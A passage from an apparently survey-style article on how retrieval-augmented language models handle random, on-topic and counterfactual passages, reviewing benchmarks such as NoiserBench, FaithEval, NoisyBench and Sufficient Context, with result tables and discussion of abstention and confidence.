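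A larger gap in the retest concerns the 35% gain, which came from adding random text to real search results. Mazuryk and colleagues repeated that experiment only with the original prompt and compressed Llama 2. They tested repaired prompts only with a gold passage in the near layout. The same artefacts probably inflated the 35% gain, but the researchers didn't check.

Leto and colleagues did add unrelated passages to search results, using a different prompt. They used ambiguous questions from ASQA that need longer answers. With five retrieved passages, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 37.6%. Adding five more passages, drawn from different levels of similarity to the question, lowered the score to between 29.8% and 35.3%. However, they put the extra passages after the retrieved ones, which moved the useful text away from the question. Llama 2 had also done worse with that layout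 in the 2024 experiment, so the two results don't really conflict.

All the models in the retest had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven reasoning models, some of them much larger, with and without one random document. All seven scored lower with the document on each of the three question sets related to retrieval. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell only from 87.3% to 85.0% on Musique, while DeepSeek-R1 fell from 70% to 41% on MultihopRAG. Both sets contain questions that take several steps of reasoning.

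More recent models seem less sensitive to random text, but they don't benefit from it either. In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) asked 270 questions about long documents and added two or four other documents of 10 to 40 pages, chosen without regard to topic. GPT-5 mini scored 76.3% with the source document alone, 76.7% with two random documents, a difference of one question, and 74.8% with four. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 lost between one and four points.

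### How much the order of passages matters

The 2024 experiment also found that the position of the gold passage had a large effect. With four random passages, Llama 2 scored 52.2% when the gold passage was next to the question, 40.0% when it was in the middle and 31.1% when it was farthest away. Mazuryk and colleagues reproduced this with the original prompt but didn't test the middle and far positions with the repaired prompt, so part of the 21-point gap between the nearest and farthest positions may come from the prompt too.

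Some of the same researchers later found a much smaller effect. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) placed one useful passage in each of five positions among four passages chosen to be only weakly distracting. Qwen2.5 7B scored 80.8% when the useful passage came first, 79.0% when it came second and 82.7% when it came last, next to the question. Accuracy was higher at both ends than in the middle, as other studies have found, but it varied by less than four points.

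They then arranged the top five results of a real search in different orders, including by rank, in reverse, and at random. For Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy stayed between 74.3% and 75.5%, and no arrangement was significantly better than a random one for any model. Their explanation is that a good search step ranks both useful passages and the most misleading ones near the top, so moving highly ranked passages to a favoured position promotes both kinds. Tests with a single gold passage, like the one in 2024, don't capture this effect and so overstate how much a real system could gain from reordering its results.

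That paper also describes the 2024 finding in much weaker terms. It cites the earlier work as showing that random passages "do not affect answer quality" and does not mention an improvement.

### NoiserBench and its beneficial noise

A second 2024 study seemed to support the claim that noise can help. Wu and colleagues built NoiserBench, which adds different kinds of noise to prompts that contain a gold passage, and classified seven types as beneficial or harmful.

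| Noise type | What it means | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Off-topic passages | Beneficial |
| Datatype | Web links or code mixed into the text | Beneficial |
| Illegal sentence | Random words strung together | Beneficial |
| Counterfactual | Passages supporting a false answer | Harmful |
| Supportive | On-topic passages without the answer | Harmful |
| Orthographic | Spelling mistakes and similar errors | Harmful |
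| Prior | Questions with a false premise | Harmful |

They based the grouping, except for prior noise, on results from Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, averaged over seven question sets. Random words raised the two models' accuracy by 3.3 and 1.7 points. Off-topic passages, the closest match to the random passages in the 2024 experiment, raised accuracy by 2.2 and 0.1 points.

The finding that off-topic passages help does not generalize across more models. When Wu and colleagues tested eight models on 300 questions from RGB, off-topic passages lowered average accuracy from 72.2% to 62.3%. Mistral 7B fell from 80.3% to 56.7% and Vicuna 13B from 80.3% to 52.0%. The researchers suggest that these passages harm weaker models and help larger ones, but Llama 3 70B gained only 0.3 points, or one question.

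Random words did better, raising the eight-model average from 72.2% to 79.6%. Almost three-quarters of that gain came from Llama 2 13B, which rose from 29.3% to 72.3%. The other seven models gained an average of 2.3 points.

Llama 2's low starting score resembles Llama 3's 14.6%. Guessing among NoiserBench's four options would score about 25%, and Llama 2 did barely better than that even with the correct answer in its prompt. It is also the only one of the eight models that the paper lists without a label such as "chat" or "instruct" or the name of a chat model. If it was the base version, which has no training in following instructions, it may often have failed to pick an option. Random words can't have given it the answers, so they more likely changed the form of its responses.

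Wu and colleagues list three possible reasons for the benefit: more standardized answer formats, clearer reasoning and greater confidence. They manually compared samples of 100 responses per question set. On average, 26 had a better format with the noise and 23 without it, while 37 had clearer reasoning with it and 31 without. The difference in format is small enough to be chance, but the samples came from several models' outputs or from models that already answered well, so they may be weak evidence about Llama 2 13B.

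The artefacts from the retest could therefore explain most of the average gain from random words, but they may not explain the two- or three-point gains in better-behaved models. The multiple-choice format rules out some of those artefacts, such as an answer key that lists only one form of a name. Counting the responses without a valid option, with and without the random words, would show how much of the gain comes from formatting.

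## Passages on the right subject that lack the answer

When a search step fails, it usually returns a passage that is on topic but lacks the answer, rather than unrelated text. For a question about who discovered penicillin, it might return an accurate passage about Florey and Chain that doesn't name the discoverer. In RAG-Bench, on-topic distractors harmed every model more than random passages did. Some of these passages do much more harm than others, though, and a wrong answer may mean that the passage misled the model or only that the model should have abstained.

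### Measuring how distracting a passage is

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, give a model a question and one passage that lacks the answer. The prompt tells the model to answer from the document, not from its own knowledge, and to reply NO-RESPONSE if the document doesn't contain the answer. The distracting effect of a passage *p* for a question *q* is the probability that the model replies with anything else:

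DE(*q*, *p*) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | *q*, *p*)

A program puts NO-RESPONSE in the answer slot and reads the probability that the model assigns to that string's first token, so the model doesn't need to write a reply.

The penicillin question can illustrate this with invented numbers. If the model gives that first token a probability of 0.15 when shown the Florey and Chain passage, the distracting effect is 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. If the probability is 0.98 with the sea otter passage, the effect is 0.02. Amiraz and colleagues call a passage a hard distractor if its effect is above 0.8 and a weak one if it is below 0.2, so the Florey and Chain passage is hard and the sea otter passage is weak.

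The 0.85 covers every reply except an abstention, so the score would be the same with 0.55 for "Howard Florey" and 0.30 for "Alexander Fleming" or the reverse. A model that answers "Fleming" has failed to follow the instruction, but the passage hasn't misled it. Amiraz and colleagues reply that they compare passages only within one question, where memory should raise all the scores about equally. That supports the rankings but not the cut-offs at 0.8 and 0.2, which apply across questions. Some passages may therefore be labelled "hard" only because the model can answer the question from memory.

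### Finding and writing hard distractors

The researchers first took the best-ranked Wikipedia passage for each question, after removing any that stated or implied the answer. They also tried a search that subtracts the answer's vector from the question's:

search vector = *E*(question) − λ*E*(answer)

This method favours passages that are close to the question but far from its answer. With λ at 0.5, it returned almost the same passages as an ordinary search, and at 2 it returned passages that were off the subject, so they set λ to 1.

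Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote four more kinds. For the penicillin question, they might look like this:

- **Related topic:** "Florey and Chain tested penicillin on mice in 1940."
- **Hypothetical:** "Had Lister kept his mould cultures, penicillin would have been his discovery."
- **Negation:** "It is a common misconception that Louis Pasteur discovered penicillin."
- **Uncertain claim:** "Penicillin may have been discovered by Ernest Duchesne."

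Uncertain claims were the most distracting of the four on average, and related-topic passages the least. This is a slight problem for the study, because an uncertain claim presents a wrong answer, though with a hedge, and so is closer to a counterfactual passage than to the Florey and Chain text.

Real search results were even more distracting. The most distracting passage came most often from an ordinary search followed by a reranker, a second model that reads each result alongside the question and reorders the list. One question was when the cartoon *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network. The answer is April 2005, but a retrieved passage accurately described a later English dub that reached the channel on September 29, 2007, a date that looks like an answer to the question. Llama 3.2 3B gave the 2007 date even with the gold passage in the prompt.

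### Whether models agree

The study covers seven Llama, Falcon and Qwen models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The models' scores had a strong rank correlation, and Amiraz and colleagues conclude that distraction depends mostly on the passage and little on the model. The *One Piece* passage, which scored 1.0 for all seven models, supports this conclusion.

Other examples in the same paper fit less well. A passage saying that people wrongly link a Willie Nelson song to *Smokey and the Bandit II* scored 0.04 for Llama 3.3 70B and 1.00 for two of the 3-billion-parameter models. A passage about the rhyme "Roses are red" scored 0.09 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.98 for the larger Llama 3.1 8B. Models can agree on which passages are worse and still differ greatly in how often a given passage misleads them. Almost every passage scored as distracting for Falcon 3 3B, because it often did not follow the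 instruction to abstain.

The measure predicts harm in a more ordinary prompt. The table shows percent accuracy on Natural Questions with the gold passage alone, and how many percentage points accuracy drops when one distractor is added, averaged over both orders of the two passages.

| Model | Gold alone | Lost with a weak distractor | Lost with a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
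| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6 | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Falcon 3 3B | 78.5 | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 84.1 | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 80.9 | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.4 | 2.0 | 8.7 |

Hard distractors cost every model between 6 and 12 points, and the 70-billion-parameter model lost nearly as much as the 8-billion one.

### What training on hard distractors gains

Amiraz and colleagues trained two Llama models on three versions of a dataset of 800 questions with five passages each. The first version used the top search results, and the second used the top reranked results. In the third, half the prompts had a relevant passage and four hard distractors, and the other half had five hard distractors. The test prompts mixed all three types equally. These are the scores of Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, in percent.

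| Training passages | All test prompts | Prompts with a relevant passage | Prompts without one | Ordinary search results only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 56.7 | 12.8 | 48.2 |
| Search results | 46.9 | 62.4 | 21.0 | 54.9 |
| Reranked results | 47.0 | 63.2 | 19.9 | 53.6 |
| Hard distractors | 49.4 | 59.8 | 32.0 | 51.8 |

Training on hard distractors gave the best overall score here. Its largest gain over ordinary training in the study was about 7.5 points, for the smaller model on another question set. Only the last column resembles normal use. In that column, the 8-billion-parameter model scored higher on all four question sets after training on plain search results than after training on hard distractors. The overall advantage of hard-distractor training came from test prompts built like its training data.

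The gain also came mainly from prompts with no relevant passage, where the model has to rely largely on memory to answer correctly. The training prompt gave the model no option to abstain, and training rewarded the true answer even when none of the passages contained it. The training method therefore teaches the model to answer when the passages are useless, which the paper's measure counts as a failure.

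### When the passages are sufficient

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) classifies all the passages retrieved for a question as a single context. The context is sufficient if it supports some plausible, definite answer. In one of the paper's examples, the question is which country Ali lives in. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

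The definition doesn't mention the true answer, so a program can apply it while a system is running, before anyone knows the answer. Oddly, the passage crediting Joseph Lister with penicillin counts as sufficient context because it gives a definite answer, though a false one. Adding the Fleming passage makes the context insufficient, because the two passages contradict each other.

Joren and colleagues had people label 115 deliberately difficult items and tested automatic labellers on them. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched the human labels 93% of the time. Checking whether the text contains the true answer, which is roughly how RGB sorted its documents, matched them 81% of the time.

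The Gemini labeller was then run on three existing question sets. It labelled the context sufficient for 77.4% of FreshQA questions, whose sources people had chosen by hand, but for only 44.6% of Musique questions, whose passages come with the dataset. If the scorer counted only right answers, a model that abstained whenever the context was insufficient would therefore score nothing on more than half of the Musique questions.

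### Wrong answers in place of abstentions

On the 52 human-labelled items with insufficient context, the models of 2024 responded as follows, in percent. One item is worth about two points.

| Model | Wrong | Abstained | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4 | 61.5 | 23.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19.2 | 73.1 | 7.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 34.6 | 55.8 | 9.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.5 | 53.8 | 9.6 |
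| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.4 | 50.0 | 9.6 |

Even when the context was sufficient, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 14.3% of items wrongly. Claude answered only 3.2% wrongly but abstained on 11.1%.

Models also abstained less when given passages. Claude's abstention rate fell from 84.1% without retrieval to 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is expected, since the passages often do answer the question. Joren and colleagues suspect that having any text at all makes a model more likely to answer.

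Joren and colleagues tried to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to abstain by fine-tuning it on 2,000 Musique questions, replacing the answer with "I don't know" in 400 cases where the context was insufficient. After training, abstentions fell from 11.8% of test questions to 2.2%, and wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. The model seems to have learned mostly from the other 1,600 examples, which all trained it to give an answer.

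### Right answers from insufficient passages

On the three larger question sets, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 33% to 61% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Joren and colleagues read such cases and found several reasons for the correct answers.

Some correct answers were luck, as with yes-or-no questions or a choice between two bands. In other cases, the passages supplied one fact and the model supplied the next. For example, one question asked about the sitcom *Married... with Children*, but the context listed only the actresses in a film, not the roles they had played in the sitcom. A passage could also clarify an ambiguous question without answering it. A few cases were mistakes by the labeller or the grader.

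The researchers think the model simply recalled most of the correct answers, though many remained after they removed the questions it got right closed-book. Removing those questions doesn't entirely rule out recall, because closed-book answers vary a great deal with the wording of a question, and an on-topic passage may help a model recall a fact that it failed to produce without one. If so, a passage that lacks the answer can still be useful, and a benchmark that counts it as noise will not measure that benefit.

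### Why a better search engine can make matters worse

The better a search engine matches passages to questions, the more its mistakes look like right answers. Amiraz and colleagues found that answerless passages near the top of the ranking were more distracting than those lower down, for every search method and model they tested. Adding the reranker increased the average distracting effect of the top five. They also cite a 2024 study by Bowen Jin and colleagues in which models made more mistakes when given irrelevant results from strong retrievers than from weak ones.

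A stronger search engine can still improve overall accuracy, even if the passages it returns without the answer are more convincing. In an invented example, a weaker engine finds the answer for 60% of questions. The model is right 80% of the time when the answer is present and 30% when it isn't, so its accuracy is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 60%. A stronger engine finds the answer for 75% of questions, but the model is right on only 20% of the rest because the distractors are more convincing. If the model is still right 80% of the time when the answer is present, overall accuracy rises to 65%. If the distractors also lower that 80% to 74%, overall accuracy is 60.5%, only half a percentage point higher than with the weaker engine.

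Better retrieval still seems to improve correctness in practice. In *IRB*, Do, Taleka and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 questions from recent Wikipedia articles and the sources they cite. They concluded that improving the retriever was a more cost-effective way to raise correctness than using a larger model. Both findings can be right, because better search can reduce the number of errors while making the remaining ones harder to catch.

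The evidence on confidence is less clear. *NOVA* compared BM25, which matches words, with Contriever, which compares vectors. With Contriever, all four models' stated confidence was further from their accuracy, by 0.006 to 0.051 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the two methods return different kinds of text, so search quality may not be the reason for the difference.

Liu and colleagues argue that no small retriever can filter out every distractor. To see that "Bob is exhausted" answers "How does Bob feel?", a model has to connect "exhausted", the right "Bob" and "feel". Attention compares tokens two at a time, so connecting three takes several layers or a large internal representation, and the requirement grows with the length of the text. This is a plausible explanation for why passages on the right subject get through without containing the answer. But showing that the requirement grows with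 length doesn't establish that any particular reranker is too small for a 100-word passage.

### Reasoning models and on-topic distractors

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which might give them a chance to notice that a passage doesn't help answer the question. Lee and colleagues gave on-topic distractors to the same seven reasoning models they had tested with random documents. Their benchmark, NoisyBench, has 2,766 questions from 11 existing test sets. The three retrieval sets already included on-topic distractors, so they used those. The table shows scores without and with these distractors.

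| Model | SealQA | MultihopRAG | Musique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.6 → 64.0 | 84.0 → 33.0 | 87.3 → 37.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.4 → 59.2 | 77.0 → 31.0 | 82.0 → 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.4 → 41.4 | 70.0 → 63.3 | 80.0 → 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 → 37.6 | 77.0 → 72.4 | 85.0 → 64.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 54.4 → 41.5 | 65.0 → 28.0 | 75.0 → 22.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.8 → 31.7 | 75.8 → 29.0 | 70.0 → 16.2 |
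| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 36.0 → 21.1 | 73.0 → 26.0 | 60.0 → 8.1 |

Every model scored below its clean score on every set. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best clean scores but lost about 50 points on two sets, while DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b lost far less on those two and more on SealQA. Many NoisyBench scores count a question as solved if any of several attempts is right, which makes such large drops more striking.

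The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, is for the smallest DeepSeek model and uses a harmonic mean over all 11 sets. A harmonic mean depends heavily on the lowest scores, so one tool-use score that fell from 10.2 to 0.8 pulled it down sharply. The ordinary average for the same model falls by about 45%.

Lee and colleagues also grouped the questions by how closely the distractor resembled the question. As the resemblance grew, the models reasoned for longer and were right less often. Longer distractors didn't produce longer reasoning, so the models weren't reasoning longer just because they had more to read. The researchers conclude that more reasoning often makes performance worse when distractors are present, but the data fit equally well with a confusing passage causing both the long reasoning and the wrong answer. Testing between these explanations would require holding the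 question and distractor fixed and varying only how long the model may reason.

Do and colleagues found that reasoning models were more reliable than other models when retrieval returned the wrong text. They compared models that reason with models that don't, whereas the NoisyBench analysis compares longer and shorter reasoning, so the two findings don't really conflict. Reasoning could well help overall even if the longest attempts tend to be those in which the reasoning has gone wrong.

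Prompting the models to find the relevant text first made little consistent difference. Lee and colleagues had more success with reinforcement learning, especially when they added a reward for picking out the useful source. All three models they trained had their best average scores with this extra reward. But on the retrieval sets with on-topic distractors, the smallest DeepSeek model did slightly better without it. Its Musique score rose from 8.1 to 34.3 with a reward for correct answers only, and to 30.3 with the extra reward.

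### Search agents

A search agent uses the results of each search to choose its next query, so an early distractor can affect every later query. In NoisyBench, giving reasoning models tools such as a retriever raised their scores on clean questions but lowered them when distractors were present.

*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) describes one way that searches return related passages without the answer, using multi-step chemistry questions. The search sometimes fixed on a similar but wrong family of compounds and kept retrieving more about it. Among questions that the models got wrong without any context, average accuracy was 30.9% in runs with this error and 84.8% in the others. The error is probably more common on harder questions, which the models would miss more often anyway, so it likely doesn't account for the whole gap.

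Letting the agent choose what to read may help. In *SEEDS* (2026), the agent previews each document before deciding whether to admit it. The test replaced up to 80% of the answerless documents with others on the same topic and kept every document with the answer. Agents that always read the top of the list got worse, while the one with previews gained 1.3 points at 80% replacement. *DeepResearch-Slice* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and cuts the retrieved text to the few spans most likely to matter. This raised Qwen2.5 7B's average score on six question sets from 19.1% to 33.0%. The span selector was trained on labeled evidence and the answering model was not, so some of the gain may come from the selector finding the answer first.

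Agents do much worse when the extra document states a false answer. *DRNOISE* (2026) has 100 tasks in which no single document states the answer, so an agent has to combine several business records. For example, it has to use safety certificates and delivery logs to work out which supplier met two conditions. Adding one short report with a false answer to each task cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 81.7% to 15.7% and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 96.3% to 26.0%. On tasks they had solved without the report, GPT-5.4 gave the false answer 80% of the time and Gemini 73%. The agents tended to search less after seeing the report, and telling them to verify their answers reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

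These passages are counterfactual, so the result is only weak evidence of how models handle text that merely lacks the answer. The opposite result would also be hard to interpret. *DeepStress* (2026) points out that an agent that answers correctly when all its evidence is wrong may be robust, or may have seen the benchmark in training.

### Confidence when the passages are noisy

A user could handle a wrong answer more easily if the model reported low confidence in it. *NOVA* asked four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. It grouped the answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model gives 90% confidence for a group of answers and half are right, the gap for that group is 0.4. With three retrieved passages, the four models' average gaps ranged from 0.41 to 0.58.

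A controlled test gave two of the models the gold passage, either alone or with two bad passages. Useless passages, whether on-topic or unrelated, raised the models' average stated confidence, even though the evidence for the answer hadn't changed. Counterfactual passages barely changed confidence but widened the gap by roughly a third.

Lee and colleagues seem to find the reverse. They measured how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and this uncertainty rose steadily as they added up to ten on-topic distractors. But the two studies measure different things. A model's token-level uncertainty may be higher while it writes an answer, even if the confidence score it gives at the end is also higher. If so, systems that can read the token probabilities should probably rely on those more than on the score.

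### When the model knows the answer anyway

RGB's abstention test and FaithEval's unanswerable items count only an abstention as correct, and the instruction used to measure the distracting effect also requires one. One objection is that someone who asks who discovered penicillin wants to hear "Alexander Fleming" from a model that knows it, whatever the search returned. Joren and colleagues accordingly define ideal behaviour as answering if the passages and the model's own knowledge are together sufficient, and abstaining otherwise. *NOVA* has a similar rule that if none of the passages help, the model should ignore them and answer from memory.

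The objection holds for penicillin. Whether it holds in general depends on how often the model is wrong when it answers from memory. In the table of insufficient contexts above, GPT-4o gave 23.1% correct answers and 15.4% wrong ones, so if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, it did better by answering than it would have by always abstaining. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave four wrong answers for every right one and would have done better by abstaining. If a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a right one does good, as it easily might in medicine, GPT-4o should have abstained too.

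A model could avoid this trade-off if its stated confidence reliably separated its right answers from its wrong ones, but for the small models in *NOVA* it mostly didn't. Llama 3.1 8B stated higher confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one in only about 57% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The best of the four small models reached 68%.

Joren and colleagues got better results by combining two weak signals, the model's own confidence and the label for sufficient context. A simple statistical model turned these into a risk score, and the system abstained when the score was too high. On HotpotQA, this raised accuracy on the answered questions by more than 10 points for Gemma 2 27B at its most cautious settings, and by more than 5 for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of the questions. The label did not help Gemma on Musique, where the model was seldom right.

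A model can also say that the passages don't contain the answer and then give one that it labels as coming from memory. That is probably the best reply to the penicillin question for most users. The benchmarks have no settled way to score it, because a search for the refusal phrase would count it as an abstention, while contains-answer scoring would count it as correct.

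## FaithEval: credit for following a false passage

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) counts an answer from memory as wrong, even when it is true. Each prompt includes an instruction to answer "using only the information provided in the context", and the answer key depends on the context alone. The benchmark applies this rule to contexts that lack the answer, contradict themselves, or support a false answer about basic science.

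### Missing, conflicting and false answers

FaithEval builds two of its tasks from ten existing question sets that pair each question with a passage. For about 2,400 unanswerable items, GPT-4o rewrote the passage so that it no longer supported the answer. One question asks whether more commuters in Dallas carpooled or used public transport in 2009, but the rewritten passage gives those figures only for 2015. An extra instruction tells the model to reply "unknown" if the passage doesn't contain the answer.

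For each of 1,500 inconsistent items, GPT-4o generated a second answer and rewrote the passage to support it. The prompt contains both versions of the passage. In one item, the tiger in *Life of Pi* is named Richard Parker in one version and William Shakespeare in the other. The instruction tells the model to reply "conflict" if the context gives more than one answer.

The 1,000 counterfactual items come from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. These questions had no passages, so GPT-4o wrote several paragraphs of false evidence for one wrong answer to each question. Unlike RGB, FaithEval doesn't warn the model that the text may contain errors.

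A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, checked that each new passage supported the intended answer and no other. Three crowd workers then voted on each inconsistent item. Workers also reviewed the unanswerable items and agreed more than 98% of the time. The final check on the counterfactual items was weaker, because a program looked only for each word of the false answer anywhere in the passage. Only 68.9% of passages passed a stricter search for the whole phrase. Scores on that subset followed the same pattern as scores on the full set, so loosely worded passages probably don't explain the results.

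### One item from question to score

Ming and colleagues illustrate the counterfactual task with a question about wood:

1. The original question asks which statement best explains why a tree branch floats on water. The correct option is "Wood is buoyant".
2. The researchers pick one of the wrong options at random, in this case "Wood is magnetic".
3. GPT-4o writes a passage to support it, with iron-like compounds in the cells of wood and early shipbuilders who used magnetized timber.
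4. GPT-4o-mini checks that the passage supports this option and doesn't also say that wood is buoyant. The word search follows.
5. The tested model receives the passage, the question, the original four options and the instruction to use only the context. It scores a point for "Wood is magnetic" and nothing for "Wood is buoyant".

FaithEval scores a reply by whether it contains the expected answer, so a model could also earn the point with "The passage claims that wood is magnetic, but branches float because wood is buoyant." It would not earn the point with "Wood is buoyant, and the passage is wrong about magnetism", which makes the same correction. Such replies were probably rare, since the prompt asks for the exact answer.

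### The 2024 results

Ming and colleagues tested 18 models, all released by September 2024, so the scores are dated. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists the counterfactual scores, which the FaithEval paper shows only in a chart. The table gives percentages for seven of the models. For the other two tasks, a reply counts only if it contains the exact word "unknown" or "conflict".

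| Model | Counterfactual | Unanswerable | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 75.7 | 6.3 | 2.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.9 | 62.1 | 94.4 |
| Command R+ | 73.6 | 39.6 | 51.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.5 | 37.6 | 37.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.2 | 47.9 | 56.3 |
| GPT-4o | 47.5 | 59.7 | 93.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 41.2 | 46.8 | 85.5 |

GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the original science questions correctly closed-book, but when given a passage supporting a false answer, it gave that answer only 47.5% of the time. People found the intended answer in 95% of a separate subset, so the passages were clear enough. When GPT-4o didn't follow the passage, it presumably chose the true answer most of the time, given its closed-book accuracy, but the scores don't distinguish this from choosing another wrong option.

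Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, scored highest on the counterfactual task and lowest on the other two. It ranked eighth of the 18 models closed-book, so a lack of scientific knowledge alone can't explain why it followed the false passages. A model that takes an answer from the passage whenever it can, without detecting gaps or contradictions, would produce this pattern. A high counterfactual score is therefore poor evidence of careful reading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well on all three tasks, so a model can follow false passages and still detect missing or contradictory evidence. In several families, including Llama 3.1, the smaller model followed false passages more often than the larger one.

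Scores on unanswerable items ranged from 6.3% to 62.1%. A looser scoring method, which accepts other ways of saying "unknown", raised Phi-3-medium's score from 7.4% to 25.3% but changed the scores of GPT-4o and Claude by less than a percentage point. Some of Phi-3-medium's gain may be spurious, because the accepted expressions include the bare word "not", so an answer like "carpooling, not transit" would count as abstaining.

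Abstention also varied with the source of the question. Claude abstained on 83.2% of the biomedical items but only 22.8% of those from SearchQA, which pairs quiz clues with text from a search engine. Models can often answer quiz clues from memory, which may explain some of the gap. Asking models to explain their reasoning helped, but the best score on unanswerable items was only 71.8%.

Jeripity Venkata's test gives some indirect evidence about newer models, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 nearly always repeated a single false sentence. But those questions weren't about basic science, and the prompt didn't list the true answer among the options, so we can't tell from the result how either model would do on the magnetic wood question.

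### What a warning about conflicts costs

Telling a model to look for conflicts can lower its accuracy when the passages contain none. Ming and colleagues added the "conflict" instruction to prompts with ordinary, consistent passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.85, and GPT-4o's from 0.85 to 0.83. Claude's accuracy fell most on DROP, a set of questions that often require arithmetic, from 0.94 to 0.84.

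The researchers call this sycophancy, meaning the model adjusts its answer to what the user seems to expect. A simpler explanation is that the instruction causes false alarms, as any warning might.

Whether the instruction helps overall depends on how common conflicts are. Suppose Claude never reported a conflict without the instruction and caught 94.4% of them with it, but the instruction spoiled 5% of ordinary answers. If a missed conflict and a spoiled answer were equally bad, the benefit and harm would balance when about 5% of prompts contained a conflict (0.944 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05 × 0.95). Augenstein's group found that conflicts between a model's memory and real retrieved evidence were rare. If disagreements between passages are also rare, many systems could do better without the instruction, unless a missed conflict is much worse than a false alarm.

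### Is a low counterfactual score a fault?

Users have good reasons to want a model that follows its documents. A company's contract may contain unusual terms, a medical guideline may have changed since the model was trained, and a novel has its own facts. In each case, the model should answer from the document rather than from memory. A model also can't always distinguish a false passage from a correct update, and a user who tells it to rely only on the context has in effect decided that it should follow the passage either way.

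Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Thomson*, a report on models for law, tax and journalism, that a very old precedent may still be binding while another has been replaced by a later ruling. A legal assistant would be dangerous if it relied on its memory over a new judgment, or if it repeated whichever judgment the search step returned.

FaithEval's counterfactual items don't resemble these cases very closely, though. Ming and colleagues chose school science because the answers don't depend on context, which makes the conflict with memory unambiguous, but these are also the facts least likely to have changed. A model that rejects the passage saying magnetism makes branches float might still accept one naming a company's new chief executive, though Augenstein's group found models harder to persuade on changeable facts than on fixed ones.

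Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, argue that tests should use accurate passages that contradict a model's mistaken memory. They built one, CoFaithfulQA, by asking a model each question five times without a passage and keeping its most common answer if it appeared at least three times. They then kept only the cases where two other models both classified this answer as contradicting the passage. People agreed with these classifications about 90% of the time.

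Given the accurate passages, Llama 3 8B repeated its mistaken answer in 10.9% of responses. On the simplest part of ConFiQA, a question set whose passages contain invented facts, it gave the remembered answer 38.5% of the time. That part needs only one step of reasoning. The model was therefore much more likely to follow a true correction than an invented one.

The two sets contain different questions, so this isn't a clean comparison. A plausible reason for the difference, though, is that models tend to store true facts more firmly than false ones. In a separate comparison, Huang and colleagues included the less consistent answers that CoFaithfulQA leaves out. Answers that the model had given just once in five attempts reappeared only about 3% of the time after it saw the passage. If firmness of memory is a rough guide to truth, some of the resistance to passages that FaithEval penalizes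 is useful, because it protects the model against false passages while blocking relatively few true corrections.

The argument against giving credit for following a false passage is that a user who asks why branches float wants to know about branches, and the passage doesn't change which statement "best explains" why they float. The 95% score for people shows that they can work out what the passage supports, but not whether they would repeat it to a child who asked. Unlike FaithEval, RGB counts only the true answer as correct in its counterfactual test.

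Answering "Wood is buoyant" violates the instruction to use only the context. The failure is fairly mild, and in most public-facing systems it would do less harm than the answer FaithEval rewards. The most useful reply would report the passage's claim and add that it is false. A better test might ask separately what each passage says and whether that is true. The answers could then show whether GPT-4o had misread the passage or had read it correctly and declined to repeat it.

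### Prompts and preference training

The simplest way to make a model follow a passage is to change the question. Huang and colleagues tested a prompt that presents the passage as something Bob said and asks for the answer "in Bob's opinion". On the one-step questions in ConFiQA, where the passages are false, this raised the share of Llama 3 8B's responses that gave the passage's answer from 26.2% to 66.2%. On the accurate passages in CoFaithfulQA, however, the average share fell from 63.4% to 55.6%.

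Other methods retrain the model. Context-DPO, by Baolong Bi and colleagues, uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt. One response follows the passage and the other follows memory. The loss for each pair is

L = −log σ(β log [P(*y*₊) / P₀(*y*₊)] − β log [P(*y*₋) / P₀(*y*₋)])

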